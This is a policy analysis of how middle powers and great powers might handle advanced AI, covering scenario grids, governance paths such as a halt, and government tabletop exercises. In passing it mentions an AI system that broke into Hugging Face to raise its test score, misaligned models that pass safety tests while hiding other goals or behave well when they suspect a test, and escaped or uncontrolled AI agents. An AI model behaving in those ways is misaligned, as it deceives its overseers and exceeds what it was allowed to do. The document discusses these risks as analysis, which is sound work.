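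Tiered Access would leave more time for bargaining, because the best systems, though still far ahead, improve slowly enough for governments and companies to negotiate who gets which version and when. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the leading developers, and use so much frontier AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Middle powers could also get earlier access by aligning closely with the US or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds that alignment brings stability and quick access to the best technology, but leaves the junior partner vulnerable if relations sour and may force it to adopt standards it dislikes.

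If progress is fast but the gap is small, as in Transform or Die, access matters less because good models are cheap, but criminals and hostile states can afford them too. A middle power would need to change its hospitals, power grids and workplaces quickly enough to benefit from AI and survive AI-enabled attacks. It would not have to do this alone, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

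Adopt for Advantage is the calmest of the four worlds. Cheap models are nearly as good as the best, and nobody has to hurry. A country can gain by using AI sooner and better than its neighbours. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that this is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. They have strong institutions and industries for AI to improve, which the poorest countries lack, and they don't have to spend heavily on reaching the frontier first, as the United States and China do.

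The two variables are not fully independent, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge, because relying on huge amounts of computing power could both speed up progress and widen the gap. Faster progress also widens the gap directly if cheap models stay a fixed time behind. Suppose they are always six months behind, and the length of the tasks the best AI can handle doubles every year. The best systems can then handle tasks about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as long as the cheap ones can. If the length doubles every three months instead, the same lag makes the ratio four (2²). To keep it at 1.4, the cheap models would have to be only six weeks behind. Transform or Die therefore requires much faster imitators than Adopt for Advantage does.

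How much the gap matters also depends on what a country wants AI for. A slightly older model may be good enough for writing hospital letters, but a model defending a power grid has to find flaws before attackers do, so even a small disadvantage could be serious. The same country could be in the Adopt for Advantage scenario for its hospitals and the Chokepoint World scenario for its army.

Late 2026 looks more like Transform or Die than Chokepoint World, since progress is fast and downloadable models are only about three months behind. But that figure excludes models that developers withhold from the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A few decisions in Washington and Beijing could also widen the gap for everyone else.

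### Leverage, sovereign models and pooled projects

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage above all, because it is useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that factories need to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. If the Netherlands lost access to American AI, it could threaten to stop sales of the machines.

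Such a threat works only if American officials think the ally is likely enough to retaliate. Suppose the United States would gain 4 points by cutting off an ally, because that reduces the risk of theft, but would lose 10 points if the ally retaliated. If officials see a 30% chance of retaliation, their expected loss is only 3 points, so they go ahead. To deter them, the ally needs them to put the chance above 40%. That may be hard, because retaliation would also hurt the ally, which would lose customers and might lose American military protection.

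The value of the threat also depends on how long the United States would take to replace the missing part. A four-year delay would be a nuisance in a slow world and perhaps a disaster in a fast one, where four years could decide who leads. This helps explain why leverage would be worth most in Chokepoint World.

Few countries have anything like ASML, and chokepoints take a long time to build. Winter-Levy and colleagues cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both succeeded, but governments have also spent heavily on industries that never became indispensable. Countries without chip companies may have other things to offer, such as cheap, reliable energy, which Chatham House describes as a new advantage because AI uses so much of it. However, a data centre is easier to replace than ASML.

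A sovereign model, one that a country builds or controls itself, protects the country from being cut off. It works best when the gap is small, because the country can then adapt an open model at modest cost, though it still depends somewhat on whoever made the original. In Chokepoint World, the national model would fall further behind every month, leaving its owner independent but without the abilities it wanted. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND observes that no emerging power has all the inputs for frontier AI, which he lists as chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow.

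A group of countries might together have all the inputs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together, although none can match the United States or China. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a partnership of India, France and Japan that would combine Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese hardware. It cites Airbus, which European countries created in the 1960s because none could compete alone with American aircraft makers.

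Leicht wants a larger project, in which a group of allied democracies would build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, as Tom Reed reports. Ten equal partners would each pay $12.5 billion a year. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the project would work like a private AI company, with a lot of computing power, engineers hired from the leading developers, and little interference from politicians. Governments would have to treat it like a warplane, which they buy because they need it and not because it makes money.

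The United States would probably try to stop the project, for example with tariffs or by blocking sales of Nvidia's chips. The partners would have to threaten to hold back supplies such as ASML's machines, so they would need leverage before they could build anything. In Chokepoint World, the project might deliver its first good model after the important decisions had been made. If cheap models were nearly as good, $500 billion would be hard to justify. The project makes most sense in Tiered Access, where the gap is large and there is enough time to close it.

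Leicht's *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) also argued for importing frontier AI systems. Either proposal can be right, depending on the scenario. Importing is cheaper as long as the seller is reliable, but after June fewer governments could assume that.

### Nationalism in a state that doesn't lead

A middle power has no frontier system to keep from its rivals. Nationalism affects it partly through other countries' restrictions, which may apply to friends as well as enemies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power that sees AI as a military resource will also guard it from third parties, because its rival could obtain it through them.

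A middle power's nationalism usually takes the form of sovereign AI. Chatham House uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its national interests. Such a strategy may involve building a national model, insisting on local data centres, training the country's own testers, or contracting with several suppliers so that it can switch between them. A country with its own testers may even be a more useful partner in a safety treaty.

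Self-reliance and cooperation can also depend on each other. The members of Leicht's project cooperate in order to escape dependence on the United States, and the project would need threats to survive. The Netherlands would have to make a nationalist threat, to withhold its machines, in order to keep its place in a cooperative arrangement. A single score from cooperation to nationalism would be meaningless for either the project or the Netherlands unless it specified the partner.

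The United States and China already find it hard to trust each other, and a third frontier developer would reduce safety by making restraint harder. In the payoff example with a shared danger, a country had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. If it faced two rivals and gave each an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the other, it would be only 64% sure that both would. That is just under two-thirds, so restraint would fail among three countries at a level of trust that would have been enough for two. A middle power might fairly reply that it has little reason to protect an agreement between two countries that don't consult it, but it would still suffer from an accident.

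### Choosing an axis for a decision

RAND and Carnegie chose different axes mainly because they were writing for different governments. American policy affects how many countries can build AGI, so a centralisation axis is useful to an American official. A Canadian or Brazilian official can hardly affect that number and needs to know what kind of AI will be available, and at what price. Canada's exercise in the spring of 2025 considered the possible arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists national decline from adopting AI too slowly among the risks. The UK's health department had a similar reason for redefining the cooperation axis to cover whether Britain builds or buys its AI.

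As with cooperation, the uses of an axis depend partly on whether a government can influence it. A middle power can't change Carnegie's two variables, so they suit its stress tests. An American official can use RAND's centralisation axis to see where different chip controls might lead.

One objection is that the important technical questions are the same for everybody. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes eight worlds for American strategy. It explains that people who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. These assumptions are close to Carnegie's two questions, but they concern a country that sells AI rather than one that buys it. A shared set of technical axes is therefore possible, but Washington would also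 want to know how China will respond, while a middle power would want to know whether Washington will keep selling.

Carnegie's grid doesn't treat that last question as a separate uncertainty. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the United States to restrict access when the technology gives it the motive and the means. That may be right over a decade. In June, however, access disappeared after a decision in Washington and returned within 18 days, after the government reached an agreement with one company. The speed of progress and the gap between models barely changed in that time.

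A ministry in a middle power could therefore add a third question to Carnegie's grid, asking whether the United States keeps selling its best systems to allies. That would make eight combinations, but the answer matters much less when the gap is small, so the ministry could merge the four small-gap combinations into two and work with six. It would then have two versions of Tiered Access, one in which Washington honours its contracts and one in which it doesn't, and could check whether its hospitals would keep running in both.

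## Cooperation as a strategy to choose

Cooperation is partly Washington's choice, whereas a middle power has to live with whatever Washington decides. Two comparisons of strategy evaluate cooperation and rivalry as options. One recommends building towards an international halt to the most advanced AI. In the other, the best strategy depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

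### Four paths from the present

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. They judge each by four dangers: people losing control of AI, misuse by terrorists and others, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which bad rulers or values become permanent.

The world starts on the path Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch, where governments mostly leave AI companies in charge. The companies race each other, foreign states steal their models, and open releases give dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. Barnett and Scher doubt that the proposal to develop defences faster than weapons would work against biological weapons, which seem easier to make than to stop, and they note that threats of retaliation don't deter suicidal terrorists. They also expect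 governments to step in once AI affects national security. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the paper still described the world as similar to Light-Touch. Two months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

In the US National Project, the American government takes over the leading developers or works closely with them, and keeps chips and research from its rivals. It then uses AI to speed up AI research, hoping to reach superintelligence first and gain enough power to stop every other project. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail:

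- The American lead is too small.
- Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- A rival goes to war or sabotages the project.
- Progress runs into a technical limit.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage, perhaps because enemy nuclear weapons still work.
- Leaders abuse their new power, or are too afraid of abuse to use it.

If a project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, it would have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of avoiding them all. Barnett and Scher worry most about misalignment, because a rushed government would solve only the easiest safety problems.

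In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the United States and China keep each other's AI weak by threatening cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal works similarly. Each country has to notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before it succeeds. If spies need two months to find a project and saboteurs need another month to stop it, a country that can finish in ten weeks will succeed before it can be stopped. Security also has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let a rival in. The threats could escalate into war. Even if they removed the military race, countries might still build misaligned systems to make money.

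Barnett and Scher prefer the fourth path, Off Switch and Halt. They define an off switch as the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build one without agreeing that they would ever need it. If they used it, they would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer. Next they would pause development for months or years, mainly by controlling chips, and then set up a moratorium that might last decades. Narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue. Once researchers had good reason to think they could avoid a catastrophe, development could resume, perhaps in one international laboratory.

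This path's main weakness is that governments may never agree to it. MIRI later drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each path as follows.

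| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as good as every other path in all four columns, so it ranks first however a reader weighs the dangers. But the ratings are for a halt that governments have already set up. Barnett and Scher mention separately that a halt would be difficult to implement, and a fairer table would rate attempts at one, including those that fail.

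The world could also switch paths. A national project might discover that its systems were too dangerous and decide to stop. Stopping would be simpler with one central project than with many companies, but its leaders would have to give up power and win over rivals they had spent years alarming.

Threat of Sabotage could turn into cooperation more gradually. To make the threats reliable, each side might let the other monitor its data centres, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let states fly over each other's territory. The two sides might also agree to dismantle some data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. With both measures in place, they would have built much of an off switch.

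### How time and difficulty change the ranking

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt largely because they think that making AI pursue what its developers intend, known as alignment, is very hard and may take decades. If they are right, it hardly matters whether America or China builds superintelligence first, because neither could control it. They list this view among the assumptions that readers may reject.

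A comparison posted in 2024 on an online forum for AI safety researchers leaves the difficulty of alignment open. It considers three strategies:

- **Cooperative Development:** national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and society adopts defences before dangerous AI spreads.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States, perhaps with allies, nationalises its developers in fact or in effect and races to build aligned AI first.
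- **Global Moratorium:** states jointly slow or stop development above a certain level, mainly by controlling computing power.

The table simplifies the results. Its columns show the time left until AI can fully replace a person who works remotely.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy:** current methods are enough | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
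| **Moderate:** experimental methods are enough | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stricter rules, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| **Very hard:** it needs a new approach or is impossible | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

If advanced AI is more than 20 years away, ordinary regulation and research have time to work. With less time, rules arrive too late and the temptation to race grows. If it is only a year or two away, a moratorium may be best even if alignment is easy, because society has had no time to prepare for misuse.

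The results depend on the assumption that China might negotiate in good faith. If it won't, Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive than Cooperative Development, since a country that follows rules its rival ignores may lose its lead. But if alignment is very hard, a race is just as dangerous, even though distrust makes a moratorium harder to reach. The prospects for cooperation therefore affect the choice of strategy most when alignment is easy or moderately difficult.

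The forum comparison also covers how easily governments could switch strategies. They could move from Cooperative Development to either of the others, but an arms race is hard to leave. A moratorium could be followed by Cooperative Development, but AI might then advance suddenly if chips had kept improving during the moratorium. These differences favour starting with Cooperative Development when the facts are unclear and there is enough time. A failed moratorium could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers.

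### The same deadline, two opposite recommendations

Suppose American officials expect transformative AI in three years and don't trust China. In the first case, researchers find that current methods can control even very capable systems. The main dangers come from people, such as terrorists who use AI to design a virus or a hostile government that gains an overwhelming lead. Three years is too short to spread defences through society, and a moratorium would delay medical advances and require the officials to rely on a government they don't trust.

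They should choose Strategic Advantage, which means guarding the best models, pooling computing power, and using the first advanced systems to repair software and detect new diseases. They should also offer to share the benefits, because a project that openly aims at domination could start the war it is supposed to prevent.

In the second case, researchers keep finding that systems that pass safety tests secretly pursue other goals. A lead would then only make the disaster happen sooner, and Cooperative Development would fail too, because a regulator can't make companies use a safety method that nobody has invented. The officials should therefore aim for a halt, even though they distrust China.

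Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate. The sacrifice involved in pausing would help convince China that the Americans took the danger seriously. If a treaty and its inspections took nine months to arrange, a 12-month lead would be long enough. A three-month lead, like the US lead over downloadable Chinese models in late 2026, would run out before then, so both countries would have to stop at the same time.

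The officials may not know which case they are in, because a misaligned AI could behave well whenever it suspects a test. Racing by mistake could deprive everyone of their future, which is worse than delaying the benefits of AI by halting unnecessarily. This favours caution, unless the halt lets a worse government take the lead.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and it has a commanding lead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead. Anthropic believes a lead of 12–24 months may be possible.

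Its best argument is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to skip tests before release, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on safety work and still be a year ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would lose it.

Anthropic also describes Chinese developers as less careful. By 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In tests by an American government centre using a common jailbreak, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also warns that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit on their power.

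The argument could still be right even though Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. A more serious problem is that American companies also race each other, so they may not spend the extra time on safety. Some of their staff seem worried about this. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, employees of rival companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. This is close to asking for an off switch, and as Barnett and Scher hoped, people can support it without agreeing that a halt is needed.

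Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a prominent supporter of fast progress, has also become more cautious. An AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

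Anthropic supports talks with China on safety but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead. Neither of its two scenarios includes an agreement between countries that are nearly level in AI. Planners who used only these scenarios could not examine whether such an agreement was possible, or whether China would refuse to sign one that left it far behind.

### The case against a world agreement

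An organisation that could find every large group of AI chips and ban certain kinds of research would have powers that any dictator would want. Authoritarian states would have to be members and would help decide what the organisation allowed. During a moratorium lasting several decades, the politicians who had promised to limit those powers would leave office. If the organisation then permitted a single advanced project, whoever controlled it would have AI that nobody else could legally match.

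Barnett and Scher accept that central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarianism, but argue that a treaty negotiated early, with the same obligations for everyone, is safer than a halt imposed by a country that has already won the race. This is a good answer to supporters of a national project, but less convincing to people who would leave AI to private companies, since Barnett and Scher give Light-Touch the same medium rating for lock-in as the halt.

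States could also evade the agreement, and this would get easier as training methods improved. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After five years it would need about 3,000 chips, and after ten about 100, which would be far easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But research is harder to inspect than chips, and enforcing such a ban could mean watching the researchers themselves.

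The two objections reinforce each other, because making the agreement harder to evade also makes it more useful to a bad ruler. They are strongest against a long halt. After one year, the system in the example would still need 50,000 chips, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres.

### When cooperation is a choice

A stress test treats cooperation rather like the weather, which can mislead a government that is able to change the odds.

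Suppose an agreement on AI would be worth 10 points to a country. The chance of an agreement is 20% if the country makes no effort and 40% if it makes a serious effort. The country loses 1 point by making that effort, another point by preparing for rivalry, and 8 points if there is no agreement and it hasn't prepared.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat cooperation as weather:** prepare for rivalry but make no effort | 0.2 × 10 − 1 | 1 |
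| **Assume cooperation:** make the effort but don't prepare | 0.4 × 10 − 1 − 0.6 × 8 | −1.8 |
| **Try and prepare** | 0.4 × 10 − 1 − 1 | 2 |

A planner who treats cooperation as outside their control thinks the effort wastes a point, because the chance of an agreement seems fixed at 20%. If both governments think this way, neither tries, and the likely failure seems to confirm their view. A planner who assumes cooperation will happen makes the worse mistake in this example, because they prepare only for an outcome that has a 60% chance of not happening.

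The effort is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than 10 percentage points, since each point adds 0.1 to the expected payoff and the effort subtracts 1. The United States or China might manage that. A small country that could raise the chance by only one point would do better to treat cooperation as outside its control, unless it could act with others.

Preparing for rivalry can also make an agreement less likely. If preparation meant a crash programme to build superintelligence, and this cut the chance of an agreement from 40% to 15%, the third plan would be worth 0.15 × 10 − 2, or −0.5. Treating cooperation as outside one's control would then be better than pursuing it while running the programme.

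Trying to cooperate also shows what the other side will accept. Before the US–China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development. It didn't expect a treaty but thought that passing up the opportunity would be "far more foolish" than trying. The attempt had little downside. Trump refused to slow American development but agreed to the channel for reporting incidents.

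### Actions that help at both poles

Governments can prepare for rivalry in ways that also make cooperation easier. Barnett and Scher sort their most important research questions by which paths the answers would help on. Emergency planning and protecting the secrets of AI training help on all four paths. The table sorts policies the same way.

| Action | If states cooperate | If states compete |
|---|---|---|
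| **Plan how to shut down an escaped AI** | Governments can respond together | Each government can respond alone |
| **Protect models from theft** | Terrorists and states outside the agreement can't undermine it | Rivals can't catch up by stealing |
| **Keep track of AI chips** | Inspectors know where to look | Officials can detect smuggling |
| **Create legal powers to pause development at home** | The country can carry out its part of a halt | It can stop a dangerous project of its own |
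| **Keep a channel for reporting incidents** | A warning can start a joint response | An accident is less likely to look like an attack |

Washington and Beijing have already agreed on the last of these. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences.

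Protection from theft can go too far, because outsiders can't verify a project they can't see. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could agree early not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. States could still guard their models from thieves, but secret projects would be harder to hide.

Chip controls are a less certain case. They help preserve the lead that could give America time to pause, but Barnett and Scher warn that the controls may antagonise China and push it to make its own chips. That would make it harder to build monitoring into the chips China uses. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may support an agreement made soon but weaken one made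 much later.

A government can test its preparations by asking whether it would want its rival to copy them. The United States should be glad if China made a plan to contain escaped AI systems or protected its models from terrorists. It would not welcome a Chinese project to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and China has the same reason to fear an American one.

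## Intelligence Rising and government crisis exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the players, rather than a scenario writer, decide whether governments cooperate. They play governments, companies or advisers and argue about what to do, while facilitators describe what happens next. Governments can use such exercises to practise for a crisis cheaply. Researchers also study them for hints about how real leaders might behave, but this use is much harder to justify.

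### Playing both sides of the race

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race between the United States and China to develop advanced AI. Separate teams play the two governments and some AI companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn covers a long period, so a game can span many years in an afternoon.

In each turn the teams negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. A chart of technologies shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next one. Suppose the team playing an American developer is close to automating its own research. The American government can subsidise the company, regulate it or take it over. The Chinese government can offer a deal or try to steal the work, and the developer can hide its progress. Facilitators judge the results and use dice when the outcome of a move is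 uncertain. The game usually ends when someone deploys AI powerful enough to transform society, unless a catastrophe comes first.

In 2024 the facilitators published lessons from 43 games run over four years. Races started easily in the games, because companies wanted to beat their competitors and governments feared for their security. These motives also brought governments into conflict with companies in their own countries. As AI grew more powerful, governments often tried to take control of the leading developers, whether or not the companies agreed.

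Teams did reach international agreements, but these were fragile. A team that couldn't check on its rival had to worry about secret research, and a theft of AI models could upset an agreement by changing who was ahead. Unexpected crises also changed what the teams wanted.

The facilitators found that good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. These endings were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed agreements with strong verification and enforcement.

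All this fits the trust dilemma, but the people who design such games know that theory and may build it into the rules. If the rules give a rushed system a 50% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one a 20% chance, teams that agree to slow down will do better on average, whatever is true of real AI. The rules have less control over whether the players agree, so the fragility of the agreements is the more interesting result, though it too depends partly on how easily the rules let teams cheat.

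The facilitators also relied heavily on their own experience of running the games, and dramatic betrayals are easier to remember than treaties that held. Some games took place before ChatGPT existed, so players had to imagine systems that people now use every day.

A newer game from the AI Futures Project suggests that much depends on which government wants to cooperate. In one version, a competent American leadership that is very worried about AI leads an international agreement to pause development. In another, China has the competent and worried leadership, while the other players act much as people expect them to in reality. When one player tried both, the humans won easily in the American version and the AIs won easily in the Chinese one. China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since the AI's goals vary from game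 to game, but they give planners a reason to ask who would lead an agreement as well as whether states want one.

### Two Moonshots

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, everyone plays on the American side. Most sessions simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss a crisis for two hours, in two turns, and recommend what the president should do. Players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat the exercise with different groups.

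*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one such crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

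Sessions in the series normally have 10 to 16 players, so the six runs would have involved roughly 60 to 100 people. Rich Girven of RAND describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

The players first had to decide which claims to believe, since China's timetable might be unrealistic and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and to have a working relationship with AI companies before a crisis. Many recommended helping the companies with investment and looser energy rules. The players also discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

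Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Predd and colleagues note that such a response could make the military relationship between the two countries less stable.

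The crisis favours competition because the players learn at the start that China has chosen to race, which makes racing the best reply even in a trust dilemma. Some players still wanted an understanding with China, perhaps because they doubted that its decision was final or thought an offer could change it. The exercise can't show whether they were right, because nobody plays China and so no one can accept or refuse an offer.

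The disagreement also shows why more information about China might not settle American policy. Two officials could agree about what Beijing was doing and still recommend opposite responses, because they disagreed about whether China or AI was the greater threat.

### Who gets the blame

Another exercise in the series tested the common assumption that a disaster would bring rivals together. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

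In the first turn, the players' views on China depended on who they thought was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan | Enemy |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| **Uncontrolled AI** | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

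The responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help to shut down infected networks. A mistake in the first few days could therefore destroy the cooperation the United States would need a week later. This supports the earlier doubt about the treaty that follows the cyberattacks in BCG's AI Abundance scenario.

The players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. To do this, it would need help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts, and from the owners of the affected networks.

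A real incident in July 2026 was much easier to trace. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts how OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. A developer might not notice such an escape, or might keep quiet about it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises depended on what the developer chose to share, and suggests that governments could use public funding and purchasing to obtain more information.

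Shamir and colleagues also found that the crisis required international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow to help. They recommend arrangements that governments can activate quickly. For the attack on Los Angeles, this could mean agreeing in advance which American and Chinese officials would talk to each other, what evidence they would exchange and which networks each would isolate. The two governments could prepare this without trusting each other much, although each might hesitate to reveal which networks it considered vital.

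### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss future scenarios that the organisers had written in advance. Canada's exercise had no turns or opposing teams. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

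In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI build scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. These have five, two and three possible values respectively, which gives 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five of them as scenarios for 2030. Cooperation appears in most of the responses they suggest, although it is not one of the three uncertainties.

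| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall** | Little better than in 2026, but easier to control | Encourage use of AI and strengthen cyber defences |
| **Precarious Precipice** | Better than people at many tasks and perhaps one breakthrough from AGI | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| **Hypercompetition** | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
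| **Hyperpower** | One superintelligence that people can control | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| **Rogue ASI** | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that managing the risks is likely to require significant international cooperation, including between rival AI powers, for reasons that differ by scenario. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, a country that uses too little AI falls behind, while one that uses too much may depend on systems that could fail together. It can't safely choose a level in between unless its competitors do the same. In Hyperpower, whoever controlled the only superintelligence, and perhaps the army too, could ignore courts and parliaments and rule as a tyrant. They suggest that an organisation of several military powers might be a better safeguard, because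 each member could retaliate if another tried to seize the system. They add that a small faction might take over the organisation itself, so its design would matter a great deal.

The participants also found reasons to expect cooperation to fail. When they discussed a superintelligence under American control, they thought an adversary might launch a nuclear attack before the gap in power grew too wide. They considered whether the leading country might pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and continue in secret. In a world with two rival state systems, they thought export controls would be necessary but could increase tension if governments designed them badly.

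Some participants called Chinese control of the only superintelligence "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit. Several thought American control less risky because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, one suggestion was to hope that Canada could stay on good terms with the United States. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 later showed that good terms might give little protection, since it affected users in Britain and other allied countries.

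The conclusion about cooperation is more the organisers' argument than a finding of the workshop. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which ran the event, exists to advance international governance of AI, and its staff sent participants a background paper with the scenarios and their implications. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately chose extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, and three of the five involve superintelligence. If they had chosen more futures in which AI advances slowly, cooperation with rivals would have seemed less urgent. They also suggested policies without limiting themselves to what was politically feasible, so their conclusion is about what governments would need to do rather than what they are likely to do.

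None of this refutes the argument, which is strongest for a superintelligence that nobody can control, since one country can't protect itself by refusing to build it while another goes ahead. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other countries to start laying the foundations for agreements that the United States and China could join later. They consider building a shared understanding of the dangers, with rivals as well as allies, worthwhile in nearly any future. They describe an agreement that could enforce a halt to superintelligence as a "necessary bet", which matters mainly in the worst scenarios, but they want governments to prepare for it now too.

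### Players, rules and probabilities

Girven counted 52 runs of nine RAND scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours (a two-hour session with ten players counts as 20). The programme has since grown, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one later exercise, about an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic, had 119 participants over ten runs. These are large numbers for tabletop exercises, but running more sessions doesn't make the players more representative.

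In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and in one run 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then used recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. They wanted a wide range of experience, which is useful for finding problems. But people who agree to spend two hours discussing AGI probably take it more seriously than the average official.

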